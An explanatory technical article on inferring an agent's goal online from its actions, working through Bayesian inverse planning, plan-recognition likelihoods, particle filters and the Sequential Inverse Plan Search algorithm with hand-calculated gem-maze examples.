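# Sequential Monte Carlo over Partial Plans for Online Goal Inference

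## Inferring a goal while the actions are still arriving

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. Computer scientists have long studied it as plan recognition, and psychologists study it as part of theory of mind, the ability to see other people's behaviour as the product of goals and beliefs. In the online version, the observer needs an answer after every action, while the agent is still pursuing the goal. This matters most to a helper, who can do little with an answer that comes after the agent has finished or got stuck.

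Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms keep a set of weighted guesses about something hidden and revise the set as evidence comes in. In one application to goal inference, each guess consists of a goal and the first part of a plan for reaching it. The reasons for this choice are easiest to see in an example small enough to work by hand.

A person who wants one of three gems, red, yellow or blue, is walking through a maze that holds all three. Locked doors close off parts of the maze, and keys lie on the floor, each of which works only once. An observer can see the whole maze and every step the person takes, but doesn't know which gem the person wants. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a maze of this kind as one of their test cases in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

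### Two steps through the maze

What the observer wants is the goal posterior: the probability of each possible goal given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the observer's belief before the person moves. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means that the observer multiplies the two for each goal and then rescales the results to add up to one. The observer can also apply the rule after each action, using the posterior from one action as the prior for the next.

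Suppose the observer has no reason to favour any gem and gives each a probability of 1/3. The person then takes a step that someone after the red gem would take with probability 0.6, someone after the yellow gem with probability 0.3, and someone after the blue gem with probability 0.1. Because the priors are equal and these three numbers happen to add up to one, they are also the posterior probabilities.

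For the second step the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.30 for red, 0.15 for yellow and 0.02 for blue, which add up to 0.47, and dividing each by 0.47 gives about 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. Red is still twice as probable as yellow because the second step was equally likely under both goals. The step made blue less probable, but a few steps that only a person after the blue gem would take could raise its probability again. If the likelihood for blue had been exactly zero, its probability would have dropped to zero and no later evidence could have raised it.

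### Why the likelihood takes planning

The numbers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are made up. To calculate real ones, the observer has to know what a person who wanted the red gem would do at this spot in this maze, which depends on the available routes.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), 16 participants watched an animated agent move across a grid with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Two of the mazes differed only in whether the wall had a gap, and the agent took the same path around the end of the wall in both. When the wall was solid, participants rated A and B about equally likely until the agent had passed it. When there was a gap, they rated B much lower by the seventh step, since an agent heading for B could have gone straight through. An observer can count the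 untaken shortcut as evidence against B only after working out that it leads to B.

Baker and colleagues called this inverse planning, which means inferring a goal from how well planning for it would explain the observed actions. Their experiment raises a slight doubt about the calculation above, which assumes that the goal stays fixed, because the version of their model that best matched the participants allowed the agent to change its goal along the way. Most later work on goal filters keeps the simpler assumption of a single goal.

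The observer needs a likelihood for every goal, and computing each one requires some planning. Planning for even one goal can be hard in a large maze. Two standard shortcuts reduce this work in different ways.

### A table of values, or a comparison of routes

The first shortcut does all the planning in advance. For each goal g, the observer computes a number Q for every state s and every action a, which measures how well things will go for someone who wants g, takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. The likelihood of an action is then

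P(a | s, g) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the actions available in that state. A rule of this form is a Boltzmann policy. The parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Say the red gem is 6 steps away if the person turns left and 8 steps away if the person turns right, and let Q be minus the number of steps. With α at 1, the person turns left with probability 0.88. With α at 0.5 that falls to 0.73, and with α at 0 the person is tossing a coin.

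In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used this likelihood to infer an agent's reward function, which specifies how much each state is worth to the agent. A goal is a simple case, a reward function that gives reward only where the goal holds. They assumed that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and follows a stationary policy, meaning that its choice in a given state doesn't depend on how it got there. The second assumption makes the likelihood of a sequence of actions the product of the likelihoods of the individual actions.

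Once the table exists, the observer only has to look up each new action. Building the table is harder. Ramachandran and Amir described computing the best Q values for a single reward function as "an expensive operation", and the observer needs a set for every goal. The gem maze in the 2020 experiments has about 100,000 states. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that in many of their domains, value iteration, the textbook method for computing such tables, often failed to converge even after a million iterations.

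The Boltzmann model can also be unrealistic, because it assumes that an agent in effect knows the best route perfectly and sometimes slips when choosing a step. It poorly describes someone who has thought only a few moves ahead and walks confidently in the wrong direction.

The second shortcut compares whole routes and needs no table. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, ran an ordinary planning program twice for each goal. The first run finds the lowest-cost plan that complies with the observed actions, and the second finds the lowest-cost plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the odds that a person with that goal would produce the observations are exp(−βΔ), where β has the same role as α above.

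In one example, a walker moves on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, where a diagonal move costs √2 and any other move costs 1. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and about 0.8 for goal C. With β at 1, the observed steps are roughly 7.5 times as likely under C as under A. The walker never follows a shortest path to any of the six goals, so a method that assumed perfect efficiency would have ruled all of them out.

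Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later used a simpler variant as a benchmark, in which the comparison is with the best route overall:

P(route | g) ∝ exp(−β × (length of the route − length of the best route to g))

Here "the route" means the steps taken so far plus the shortest path from there to g. Suppose the shortest route to the blue gem was 12 steps at the start, but after the person's first few steps it will take at least 15 in total. With β at 1, the three extra steps multiply the blue gem's likelihood by about 0.05, while a gem the person has approached efficiently keeps a factor of 1.

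The two versions can disagree. Suppose a walker who cannot move diagonally first steps up, with one goal directly above and two others above and off to the sides. The step is on a shortest path to all three goals, so the simpler formula rates them equally. The 2010 formula favours the goal directly above, because stepping up was the only efficient way to start towards it, while a walker heading for either of the others could have started sideways just as efficiently. Ramírez and Geffner intended this result, since the observed step is more likely if the walker is heading for the goal directly above.

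The 2010 method needs two planning runs per goal, and an online observer has to repeat them whenever new actions come in. With 20 possible goals in a block-stacking task, an optimal planner took between about 1,200 and 2,100 seconds on average to solve one recognition problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took about 53 seconds but was far less accurate. When Ramírez and Geffner supplied a tenth of the agent's actions, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals every time with the optimal planner and never with the fast one. With all the actions supplied, the fast planner ranked the true goal among the top goals in only 73% of problems. The simpler variant also requires heavy computation, since it needs a new optimal plan to every goal at every step.

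The method assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that both agent and observer know the starting state. It also assumes that the best plan that fits the observations can represent all the plans that fit, and that the best plan that doesn't fit can represent all the rest. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula treats fitting and not fitting as equally likely, when not fitting should be three times as likely. The simpler variant also assumes that every goal is still within reach, which isn't safe in a maze where a person can waste the last key on the wrong door.

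### Drawing, extending, weighting and resampling

Both shortcuts deal with every goal in full. Sequential Monte Carlo, usually called particle filtering when evidence arrives over time, works with a sample instead. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, trace the method to the early 1990s and describe it in a general form that isn't specific to goals. A particle filter holds N hypotheses, called particles, each with a weight, a number that measures how well it accounts for the observations.

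The filter starts by drawing its particles at random from a distribution called the proposal. The user is free to choose the proposal, as long as the weights correct for the choice. A particle's weight is its probability under the distribution that the filter approximates, divided by its probability under the proposal. If the three gems are equally probable but the proposal picks red half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, a red particle starts with a weight of 2/3 and a yellow or blue one with 4/3. The lower weight of red particles compensates, on average, for drawing them too often.

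When an observation arrives, the filter extends each particle to cover the new moment, again by drawing from a proposal, and updates its weight. The simplest proposal is the model's own distribution over what happens next. With this choice, the update multiplies the old weight by the likelihood of the observation, as in the hand calculation. To estimate a goal's posterior probability, the filter adds up the weights of the particles that share that goal and divides by the total weight of all particles.

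Left alone, the weights drift apart until nearly all of the total sits on one particle. Resampling is the remedy. The filter draws N new particles from the old set, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and makes the weights equal again. Strong particles end up with several copies and weak ones tend to vanish. Since this adds some random error of its own, many filters resample only when the weights have become uneven enough, and the usual gauge is the effective sample size:

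ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size is N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when one particle has all the weight. A common rule is to resample when it drops below N/2.

Suppose the maze filter has thirty particles, ten for each gem, and uses the same likelihoods as before. After two steps, each red particle has weight 0.30, each yellow one 0.15 and each blue one 0.02. The effective sample size is 19.6, which is above the threshold of 15, so the filter does not resample. The person then takes a third step, with likelihood 0.6 for red and 0.1 for each of the others. The effective sample size falls to 11.9, and the filter resamples. On average the new set will hold about 27 red particles and 2 yellow ones. More often than not it will hold no blue ones, so resampling can permanently remove a goal from the filter, even the correct one.

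The effective sample size may not measure what people take it to measure, which is the number of draws from the true distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, retraced the derivation from a 1992 technical report by Kong and found so many approximations that they doubted whether the formula is a reasonable stand-in for that number. Their most useful warning for goal inference is that the formula depends only on the weights. Right after resampling it equals N, even if all N particles are copies of the same one. In the maze, it would jump from 11.9 to 30 just as the blue gem dropped out of the particle set.

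Naesseth and colleagues review proofs that the estimates converge to the right answer as the number of particles, N, grows. The N needed in practice depends heavily on the proposal, and drawing from the model can work badly when N is small and the space of hypotheses is large.

### Why a plan goes inside the particle

The maze example so far doesn't need random sampling. It has three goals with a known likelihood for each, so the observer can compute exactly the three probabilities that thirty particles would only approximate. Sampling becomes useful because the person's plan is hidden too. Strictly, the likelihood of the actions under a goal is a sum over all the plans the person might be following, each weighted by its probability given that goal. There are far too many plans to list. Ramírez and Geffner replace the sum with its largest term. A filter can instead sample the terms, by letting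 each particle hold a goal and one plan for reaching it.

If every particle held a complete plan, the filter would again need a lot of computation, because it would have to search all the way to a gem thirty times before it could weigh the first step. Much of that work would be wasted on gems that the person soon turns away from. A partial plan avoids this because the search stops when it reaches its planning budget, a limit on how many states it may examine, and returns a plan to the most promising place it has found.

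The search needs a heuristic, a quick-to-compute estimate of the remaining distance from a state to a goal, to judge which states are promising before it reaches the goal. In a maze, the heuristic can count the rows and columns between the person and the gem, ignoring walls and doors. A gem four columns and three rows away gets an estimate of 7, however long the real route is. Adding the steps already in the plan gives an estimate of the plan's total length, and the search favours states with a low total.

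A particle might then contain the goal "red gem" and the plan "right, right, up, pick up the key." For the next four steps, the filter does no planning for this particle and only checks the person's actions against the plan. When the plan runs out, or the particle reaches a state the plan did not cover, the filter searches again from that point and adds the result to the end of the plan. If plans last five steps on average and run out at different times, about six of the thirty particles need a search after any given step.

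Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the person in the maze also plans a short way ahead, walks, and plans again. The blank at the end of a particle's plan then represents what the person has not decided yet, and the observer doesn't need to fill it in before the person does. If the person had a complete plan from the outset, leaving the particle's plan unfinished would only save computation.

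## Sequential Inverse Plan Search, step by step

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), on this picture of a person who plans a little, walks and plans again. SIPS combines a particle filter with a model that simulates such a person. As the real person acts, the filter runs many simulations with different goals and gives the most weight to the ones that stay closest to what the person does.

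### The simulated person

A simulation draws a goal g once, at the start. It then repeats four further draws at every time step t:

- goal: g ~ P(g)
- plan: pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g)
- action: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)
- next state: sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)
- observation: oₜ₊₁ ~ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

The state s includes everything relevant about the maze at that moment, such as where the person stands, which doors are open and which keys the person holds. The observation o is the observer's view of that state, which may contain errors.

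Sequential Inverse Plan Search represents states and goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A state is a list of facts and numbers, and each action has preconditions and effects. For instance, unlocking a door requires holding a key, and its effects are that the door opens and one key is used up. A goal is a condition such as "the person has the blue gem".

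Unlike a Boltzmann policy, which goes directly from a state and a goal to a probability for each action, SIPS uses the goal only to form a plan, and the plan then determines the action. The simulated person looks up the current state in the plan and takes the step listed there, so any step in the wrong direction comes from a mistake in the plan, not in carrying it out.

To find the probability of a goal, the observer has to allow for all the hidden plans, actions and states that could lie behind the observations:

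P(g | o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(g) × Σ Π P(oᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ₊₁) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) P(aᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ) P(pᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ₋₁, g)

The product Π runs over the time steps so far, from i = 0 to t − 1, and gives the probability of one complete history of plans, steps and observations. The sum Σ adds these probabilities over all possible histories, and SIPS approximates the sum by sampling some of them.

### How far ahead the simulated person looks

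Whenever the simulated person needs a plan, the model first draws a planning budget η, the largest number of states that the search may expand. Expanding a state means working out where each available action would lead. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. This is like repeatedly tossing a weighted coin that lands heads with probability q, stopping at the r-th tails, and setting η to the number of heads.

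Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 states. The most likely budgets are 18 and 19. About 3% of draws are below 5, and about 4% are 100 or more. With r = 1 the most likely budget would be zero, but they preferred a peak in the middle because very short plans help an agent little and very long ones take too much computation to find.

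The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. Ordinary A* always expands the state s with the lowest total f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), the cost of getting there plus the heuristic's estimate of the remaining distance. The noisy version picks at random, with

P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where γ sets how random the search is. The usual setting was γ = 0.1, which is very little noise in a maze where each step costs 1. A state with a total of 7 is then about 22,000 times as likely to come next as a state with a total of 8. With γ at 0.5 the ratio would be only about 7. At the usual setting, then, the search differs from ordinary A* mainly in breaking ties at random, and two particles with the same goal get different plans mostly because of ties and unequal budgets.

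When the budget runs out, the search returns the path to the state it selected last. If the heuristic is informative, that path usually makes progress. But in the mazes, the heuristic generally counted rows and columns and ignored doors, so the state that looked best could be close to the gem but no help in reaching it. This is how the model simulates people who use their only key on the wrong door. For tasks without a grid, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the h_add heuristic, which estimates the cost of achieving each part of the goal separately, assuming that no action undoes the effects of another, and adds up the results.

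Randomised heuristic search had been used in this field before SIPS. In *Softstar*, Monfort, Lake and colleagues (2015) softened a heuristic search to estimate people's motives from their behaviour. They wanted to approximate an existing probabilistic model with less computation, and could bound the error. In SIPS, by contrast, the noise and the early stop are part of the theory of how the person thinks.

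### The main loop

The filter starts with k particles. Each has a weight of 1, the known starting state, an empty plan and a goal drawn from the prior. In their main tests of accuracy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used ten particles for every possible goal, so the gem maze had thirty. For each new observation, the filter does the following:

1. It computes the effective sample size. If this has dropped below k/4, the filter resamples and can then apply rejuvenation, which makes random changes to goals and plans to restore lost variety.
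2. For each particle, it applies the last action to the last state to get the particle's current state.
3. It checks whether the particle's plan contains an action for this time and this state. If so, the plan stays as it is. If not, the filter draws a budget, searches from the particle's current state and appends the result to the plan.
4. It reads the next action off the plan.
5. It multiplies the particle's weight by P(o | s), the probability of the new observation if the particle's state were the true one.

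Once every particle has gone through these steps, the filter rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The resampling threshold of k/4 is lower than the common N/2. In the earlier example with thirty particles, an effective sample size of 11.9 would not have triggered resampling under this threshold.

The filter moves each simulated person forward and checks whether they end up where the real person is, without scoring the real person's actions. A new plan can therefore affect the weight only at the next observation, after the simulated person has followed it for a step.

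The check in step 3 covers two situations: the plan has run out, or the simulated person is in a state the plan does not cover. In a deterministic maze, only the first can arise, because the person always lands on the planned square. The second would matter if people sometimes slid an extra square.

### Three particles, four observations

The example is a small maze whose squares are labeled (column, row). The person starts at (1,1), and a corridor runs along row 1 to the red gem at (7,1). A passage branches off at (3,1) and leads up to the yellow gem at (3,5). A locked door at (1,2), directly above the start, blocks the way to the blue gem at (1,4). The key to the door is at (2,1).

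The filter has one particle for each gem. To keep the example short, the partial plans contain two to four actions, fewer than a budget of 38 states would usually produce in such a small maze. The first observation is the starting position, because the algorithm begins with an action that does nothing.

| Observation | Red particle | Yellow particle | Blue particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person at (1,1) | At (1,1). Planner runs: right, right, right | At (1,1). Planner runs: right, right | At (1,1). Planner runs: right, pick up key, left, unlock door |
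| 2. Person at (2,1) | At (2,1). Next step from plan: right | At (2,1). Next step from plan: pick up key |
| 3. Person at (3,1), no key | At (3,1). Next step from plan: right | At (3,1). Planner runs: up, up | At (2,1) with key. Next step from plan: left |
| 4. Person at (3,2), no key | At (4,1). Planner runs: right, right | At (3,2). Next step from plan: up | At (1,1) with key. Next step from plan: unlock door |

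The planner runs three times at the first observation, because all the plans are empty, and not at all at the second. At the third it runs only for the yellow particle, whose two-step plan is used up, and at the fourth it runs only for the red one. That makes five searches, compared with twelve if it had replanned for every particle at every observation.

The last search is wasted because it starts from (4,1), a square the real person never visited, for a particle that is about to lose nearly all its weight. The loop extends plans before it updates weights, so it runs searches like this one. An implementation could update the weights first and get the same answer, since the weight depends only on the simulated state.

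### When a simulated path departs from the real one

By the fourth observation, the red and blue particles are in the wrong place. How much their weights fall depends on the assumed observation noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 for every number in the state, including the person's column and row. They assumed a 5% chance that the observer is wrong about each true-or-false fact, such as whether the person holds a key.

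An observer with a clear view of the maze makes no such errors, but the noise is still useful. Without it, a particle's weight would fall to zero the first time its simulation differed even slightly from the observations.

A particle at distance d from the person has its weight multiplied by exp(−d² / (2 × 0.25²)), or exp(−8d²), relative to a perfect match. Being one square off divides the weight by about 3,000, and being off by one column and one row divides it by about 9 million. A wrong fact divides it by 19 (0.95 / 0.05).

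At the third observation, the blue particle is one square behind the person and holds a key that the person left on the floor, so its weight falls by a factor of about 57,000. At the fourth, the red particle's weight falls by a factor of 9 million. The yellow particle has matched every observation and now has nearly all the weight. With three particles, the filter still won't resample, because the effective sample size can't fall below 1 and the threshold is 0.75.

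The penalty also repeats, because the filter doesn't move a stray particle back to the real person's position. A simulation that follows the right route one step late is one square behind at every observation, and loses another factor of 3,000 each time. Rejuvenation can fix this by drawing a new plan from about the point where the paths separated.

These factors only affect how particles are weighted relative to one another. If every particle in the filter is one square off, the shared error doesn't change their weights after rescaling.

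### What the delay saves

With thirty particles and an average budget of 38 state expansions per particle, processing the first observation in the gem maze takes about 1,140 expansions, while a table of values has to cover around 100,000 states for each of the three gems. Later observations usually take fewer expansions because many particles still have steps left in their plans.

Short plans also make it easier to match the person's route. Suppose a gem lies three columns and three rows away across an open floor, so there are 20 shortest routes to it, and the person takes one of them. If ten particles each commit to a complete route chosen at random from the 20, there is a 60% chance that none of them matches the person's route. If they commit to only two steps at a time, each has a 20% or 30% chance of matching the person's first two steps, depending on the steps, and the chance that all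 ten miss is about 11% or 3%. After resampling, most of the particles are copies of the ones that matched, and each draws its own next steps.

The delay is a drawback when the person has planned further ahead than the model allows. Someone may walk away from a gem to fetch a key that they will need much later, and a search that stops after 38 states may never reach the point where the key is needed.

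### What the reviewers doubted

NeurIPS published the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and made its reviews public. The area chair recommended accepting the paper but reported two main concerns: the method assumed deterministic dynamics, and it assumed that the observer knows how the agent plans.

A reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pointed out that its equations for the dynamics allow for chance, but the planner was A* working on an ordinary PDDL description, which doesn't. In the published version, they confirm that the experiments used only deterministic transitions and list environments with chance events as future work.

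The other, more serious concern was that the suboptimal test trajectories came from the same agent model that the filter then used to interpret them. One reviewer called the evaluation circular and compared it to generating data from a mixture of Gaussians, fitting a mixture of Gaussians to it and concluding that this is the right model for everything. Another asked about an agent with limited memory, which could keep only a few candidate states in mind at once. A third asked what the r "failures" in the negative binomial correspond to in a person's planning, and worried that a randomised A* could loop forever. The budget prevents this, since the search stops after η states. The paper describes r and q only as measures of how persistent a planner is.

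Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded with new experiments on mismatched agents. Several reviewers raised their scores, though they found the results hard to judge in a short response. The area chair made acceptance conditional on the authors acknowledging the limitations.

In these experiments, which appear in the published version, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues kept the filter's usual settings and gave it trajectories from other kinds of agent. They counted how often the filter ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point of each trajectory.

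| Who produced the trajectories | Gem maze | Block stacking |
|---|---|---|
| The same model as the filter's | 73% | 87% |
| Optimal planner | 80% | 80% |
| Boltzmann agent | 58% | 82% |
| Five human volunteers | 79% | 73% |

The human results are encouraging, but the sample was small. One reviewer asked whether the volunteers had made any mistakes or had just found near-optimal routes in easy tasks. If they planned almost perfectly, their data do little to test a model of imperfect planning.

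The tests also show that accuracy can depend on modeling the agents' planner correctly. When the agents' q was 0.8, which means an average budget of 8 states, the filter ranked the true gem first in 73% of problems with its own q set to 0.8 and in 53% with it set to 0.95. The largest drop in accuracy came from using the wrong heuristic. In the block-stacking task, which had five possible goals, the filter got 77% right with the heuristic the agents used and 33% with a cruder one that only counts unmet conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left open whether an observer needs a good model of other people's heuristics to infer their goals.

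### The software

SIPS runs on a set of Julia packages. The original package, *Plinf.jl*, contains the agent models and worked examples, and relies on other packages for most of its functionality. Its close successor, *InversePlanning.jl* (2023), comes from probcomp, a research group at MIT, and has the same dependencies.

Gen is a probabilistic programming system. A programmer writes the model as an ordinary program that makes random choices, and Gen tracks the probability of each choice. PDDL.jl reads the description of the maze, works out which actions are possible and computes the state that each one leads to. SymbolicPlanners.jl provides the search algorithms. GenParticleFilters.jl provides the parts of the filter, including routines for creating, updating, resampling and rejuvenating particles.

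Planning speed matters because the filter calls the planner often. Zhi-Xuan reports in *Research Statement* that PDDL.jl runs up to 36 times as fast as the planning systems Pyperplan and ENHSP. Its speed is within a factor of ten of that of Fast Downward, one of the best planners available.

The reviewer who asked about the "failures" also read the code submitted by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and doubted that it needed Gen, finding that the inference algorithm was written essentially from scratch and that the weights could be computed without Gen. This seems fair for the main loop, where the update is a single multiplication. The case for Gen is stronger for rejuvenation, because each proposed change needs an acceptance probability that accounts for every random choice in the old and new plans, and Gen calculates it automatically.

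### Storing a policy and scoring the action

The original algorithm can give a low weight to a particle that has the right goal. On the open floor, a particle whose plan goes up first loses nearly all its weight when the person goes right first, even though both paths lead to the same gem. A later version avoids this by storing a policy instead of a single path. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used an early form of this version for teams that share a goal, and two 2024 papers developed it further.

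In this version a particle holds a goal and a set of estimates Q̂(s, a), the cost of reaching the goal from state s if the first action is a. The probability of an action is

P(a | s) = exp(−β Q̂(s, a)) / Z

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with a minus sign because Q̂ is a cost. The filter now estimates Q̂ at each step by running a search of limited size around the person's current position, rather than filling in a table for the whole maze in advance. It keeps the improved estimates for later searches to build on. This general approach is called real-time heuristic search.

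*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) uses Real-Time Adaptive A*, which updates its distance estimates after each search. Suppose a search stops at a state 5 steps from where it began, with an estimated 4 steps still to go. The best route it knows of then has an estimated length of 9 steps. For a state it expanded 2 steps from the beginning, the remaining distance must be at least 7. If the old estimate for that state was 5, because the heuristic ignored a wall, the search replaces it with 7, and the next search uses the new value. As long as the first estimates are consistent and never too high, the updated ones are too.

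The main loop becomes shorter. For each particle, the filter refines the estimates around the observed state and multiplies the weight by the probability of the observed action. The filter doesn't need observation noise as a tolerance, because no separate simulated path can drift away from the real one. It does require the state and the person's action as inputs.

In the small maze, with β at 1, equal priors and accurate estimates, the first step to the right leaves the three goals equally likely, since the locked door leaves no other way to go. At (2,1), where the person could go left, go right or pick up the key, going right has probability 0.67 for someone after the red or the yellow gem, and 0.11 for someone after the blue one, who needs the key. At (3,1) the person turns up, which has probability 0.79 for yellow and 0.11 for each of the others. Multiplying these probabilities for each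 gem and rescaling gives 0.86 for yellow, 0.12 for red and 0.02 for blue. The original filter, by contrast, had already put red at about one in 9 million.

Much of that gap comes from the kind of error each model allows. The 2020 version has only planning noise. It assumes that people may choose a bad plan but carry it out exactly, so a single step can rule a plan out. The policy version also has action noise, so a person after the red gem might just have taken an odd step. A larger β would make the policy version's inferences more decisive.

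The search in this version is deterministic, so particles with the same goal and β would compute the same estimates, and the filter gains nothing from holding several copies. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation needed to cover every goal this way as O(GBT), proportional to the number of goals G, the search budget B and the number of time steps T. When there are only a few goals, the filter can hold one hypothesis for each, and random sampling becomes optional.

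The search budget no longer has to represent a person's limits. In their version of the gem maze with a human and a robot helper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed up to 262,144 states per search so that the estimates would be close to optimal. In a simulated household, high budgets caused unpredictable delays and low ones made the estimates unstable, so they replaced the search with a formula that counts the items and movements still needed.

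*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* again used the budget as part of a model of people. Participants guessed which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues looked for the settings that best matched their guesses. They tried budgets from 5 to 500, and larger ones generally fitted better, but they settled on 100, with a new search every second step, to keep the running time reasonable. Breadth-first search, which explores outwards in all directions, matched the participants slightly better than A* did. The researchers took this as a sign that people considering many possible goals may not model the details of how someone else searches for a plan.

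## How a particle filter loses the right goal

In weight collapse, the filter gives the right goal almost no probability, but it may still recover if some particle holds that goal. In extinction, no particle holds it, so more evidence won't help. Shared ancestry is less visible. Many particles hold the right goal, but they are all copies of one or two, so one unexpected step can make them all fail. The effective sample size, the usual warning sign, responds only to weight collapse.

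### Ten particles and a detour

Suppose a filter with ten particles is watching a person who wants the blue gem but has so far walked towards the yellow one. Two particles hold the yellow gem and have a weight of 0.45 each. The other eight, four for red and four for blue, have a weight of 0.0125 each. The goal posterior is 0.90 for yellow and 0.05 for each of the others, and the effective sample size is

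ESS = 1 / (2 × 0.45² + 8 × 0.0125²) = 1 / 0.40625 ≈ 2.46

This is weight collapse. The filter has ten particles, but its estimate depends on about two of them. The effective sample size is just under SIPS's threshold of one quarter of the particles (2.5 here), so the filter resamples.

Such uneven weights are normal under SIPS's usual noise settings, which divide a particle's weight by 19 for a wrong fact and by e⁸, or about 3,000, for being one square off. If ten particles start with equal weights and eight of them get one fact wrong, the effective sample size falls from 10 to 2.9. If the eight are one square off instead, it falls to 2.0 in a single observation.

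Collapse can reverse if the filter does not resample. Suppose the person's next step matches the plans of all four blue particles but is one square off from the plans of the other six. The blue particles' total weight stays at 0.05, while the others' falls from 0.95 to about 0.0003. After rescaling, the probability of blue is over 99%.

Now suppose the filter resamples first by drawing ten particles with replacement in proportion to weight. Each draw misses blue with probability 0.95, so the chance that all ten miss is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Say the new set has nine yellow particles and one red. When the person takes the same step towards the blue gem, all ten particles are one square off, and their weights fall by the same factor of 3,000. Rescaling cancels the loss, and the filter still gives yellow a probability of 90%. Its effective sample size is 10, the highest possible value.

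Doucet and Johansen (2008) acknowledge in *A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing* that resampling is wasteful when a particle with a low weight now would have a high one at the next step. They add that it is easy to invent artificial problems where this happens. It also happens naturally in goal inference, because someone who has to fetch a key may spend several steps walking away from their goal.

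Filters resample anyway because not resampling is usually worse. In one of Doucet and Johansen's examples, the proposal at each step is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2, where the correct value is 1. After 1,000 steps without resampling, a filter would need about 2 × 10²³ particles to estimate the model's normalising constant with a relative variance of 1%. By their formula, a filter that resamples at every step would need about 5,000.

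### Each particle draws its goal only once

Particle filters often track a quantity that keeps changing, such as a car's position. A filter can lose the right position and find it again, because every extension moves the particles a little at random. In SIPS, extending a particle never changes its goal, so if resampling removes the last blue particle, extension cannot produce another. Rejuvenation can, by proposing new goals, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran their main accuracy tests without it, so any goal that disappeared in those runs could not return.

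A particle filter is poorly suited to inferring a fixed goal because the goal posterior depends on the first time step, which is the part of the history that the filter represents worst. Doucet and Johansen point out that every round of resampling reduces the number of distinct values left from that step. For any finite number of particles, a method that depends on complete histories will therefore fail if it runs long enough. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, state that under mild conditions the error about the current state does not grow with time, while the error about the whole path typically grows at least quadratically.

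If a goal has a share p of the weight and the filter draws N particles, the chance of losing that goal in one round of this kind of resampling is (1 − p)ᴺ. A goal with 2% of the weight disappears with probability 0.55 when there are 30 particles and 0.05 when there are 150.

Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, also use a filter with fixed goals, but it discards them more crudely. The filter infers where a moving agent is heading, how large its target area is and when it means to arrive. Each particle's values for these three quantities never change, so the filter needs many particles, as Wang and colleagues note. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold N₀, the filter keeps only the N₀ particles with the highest weights and copies them in proportion to weight, rounding the number of copies down. It fills any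 remaining places with new particles drawn at random.

With N₀ = 3, this rule would give each yellow particle in the example four copies. The third particle kept would get none, because its share rounds down to zero, and the remaining two places would go to new random particles. Blue could then survive only if one of these new particles had it as its goal. Each new particle would have a tenth of the weight, the same as each copy, even if its goal fitted the earlier observations badly. Random restarts can bring back a lost goal, but they also distort the posterior.

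### How the threshold changes the risk

The threshold affects how much weight a weak goal still has when the filter resamples. Suppose the two yellow particles had gained weight gradually. With the common threshold of N/2, the filter would have resampled once they passed 0.3 each, when the other eight still had about 0.05 each. Blue would have had 20% of the weight and about an 11% chance of being lost, compared with 60% at the lower threshold. But a higher threshold also makes the filter resample more often, and each round carries some risk of losing a goal. Under SIPS's usual noise, the choice of threshold may make little difference, because a single square's error can push the effective sample size below both thresholds at once.

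The lower threshold does help when there are few goals. In the gem maze with ten particles for each of the three gems, if only the ten yellow particles match the person's path, the effective sample size is about 10. This is above the threshold of 7.5, so the filter doesn't resample. Red and blue stay in the set with tiny weights and can recover.

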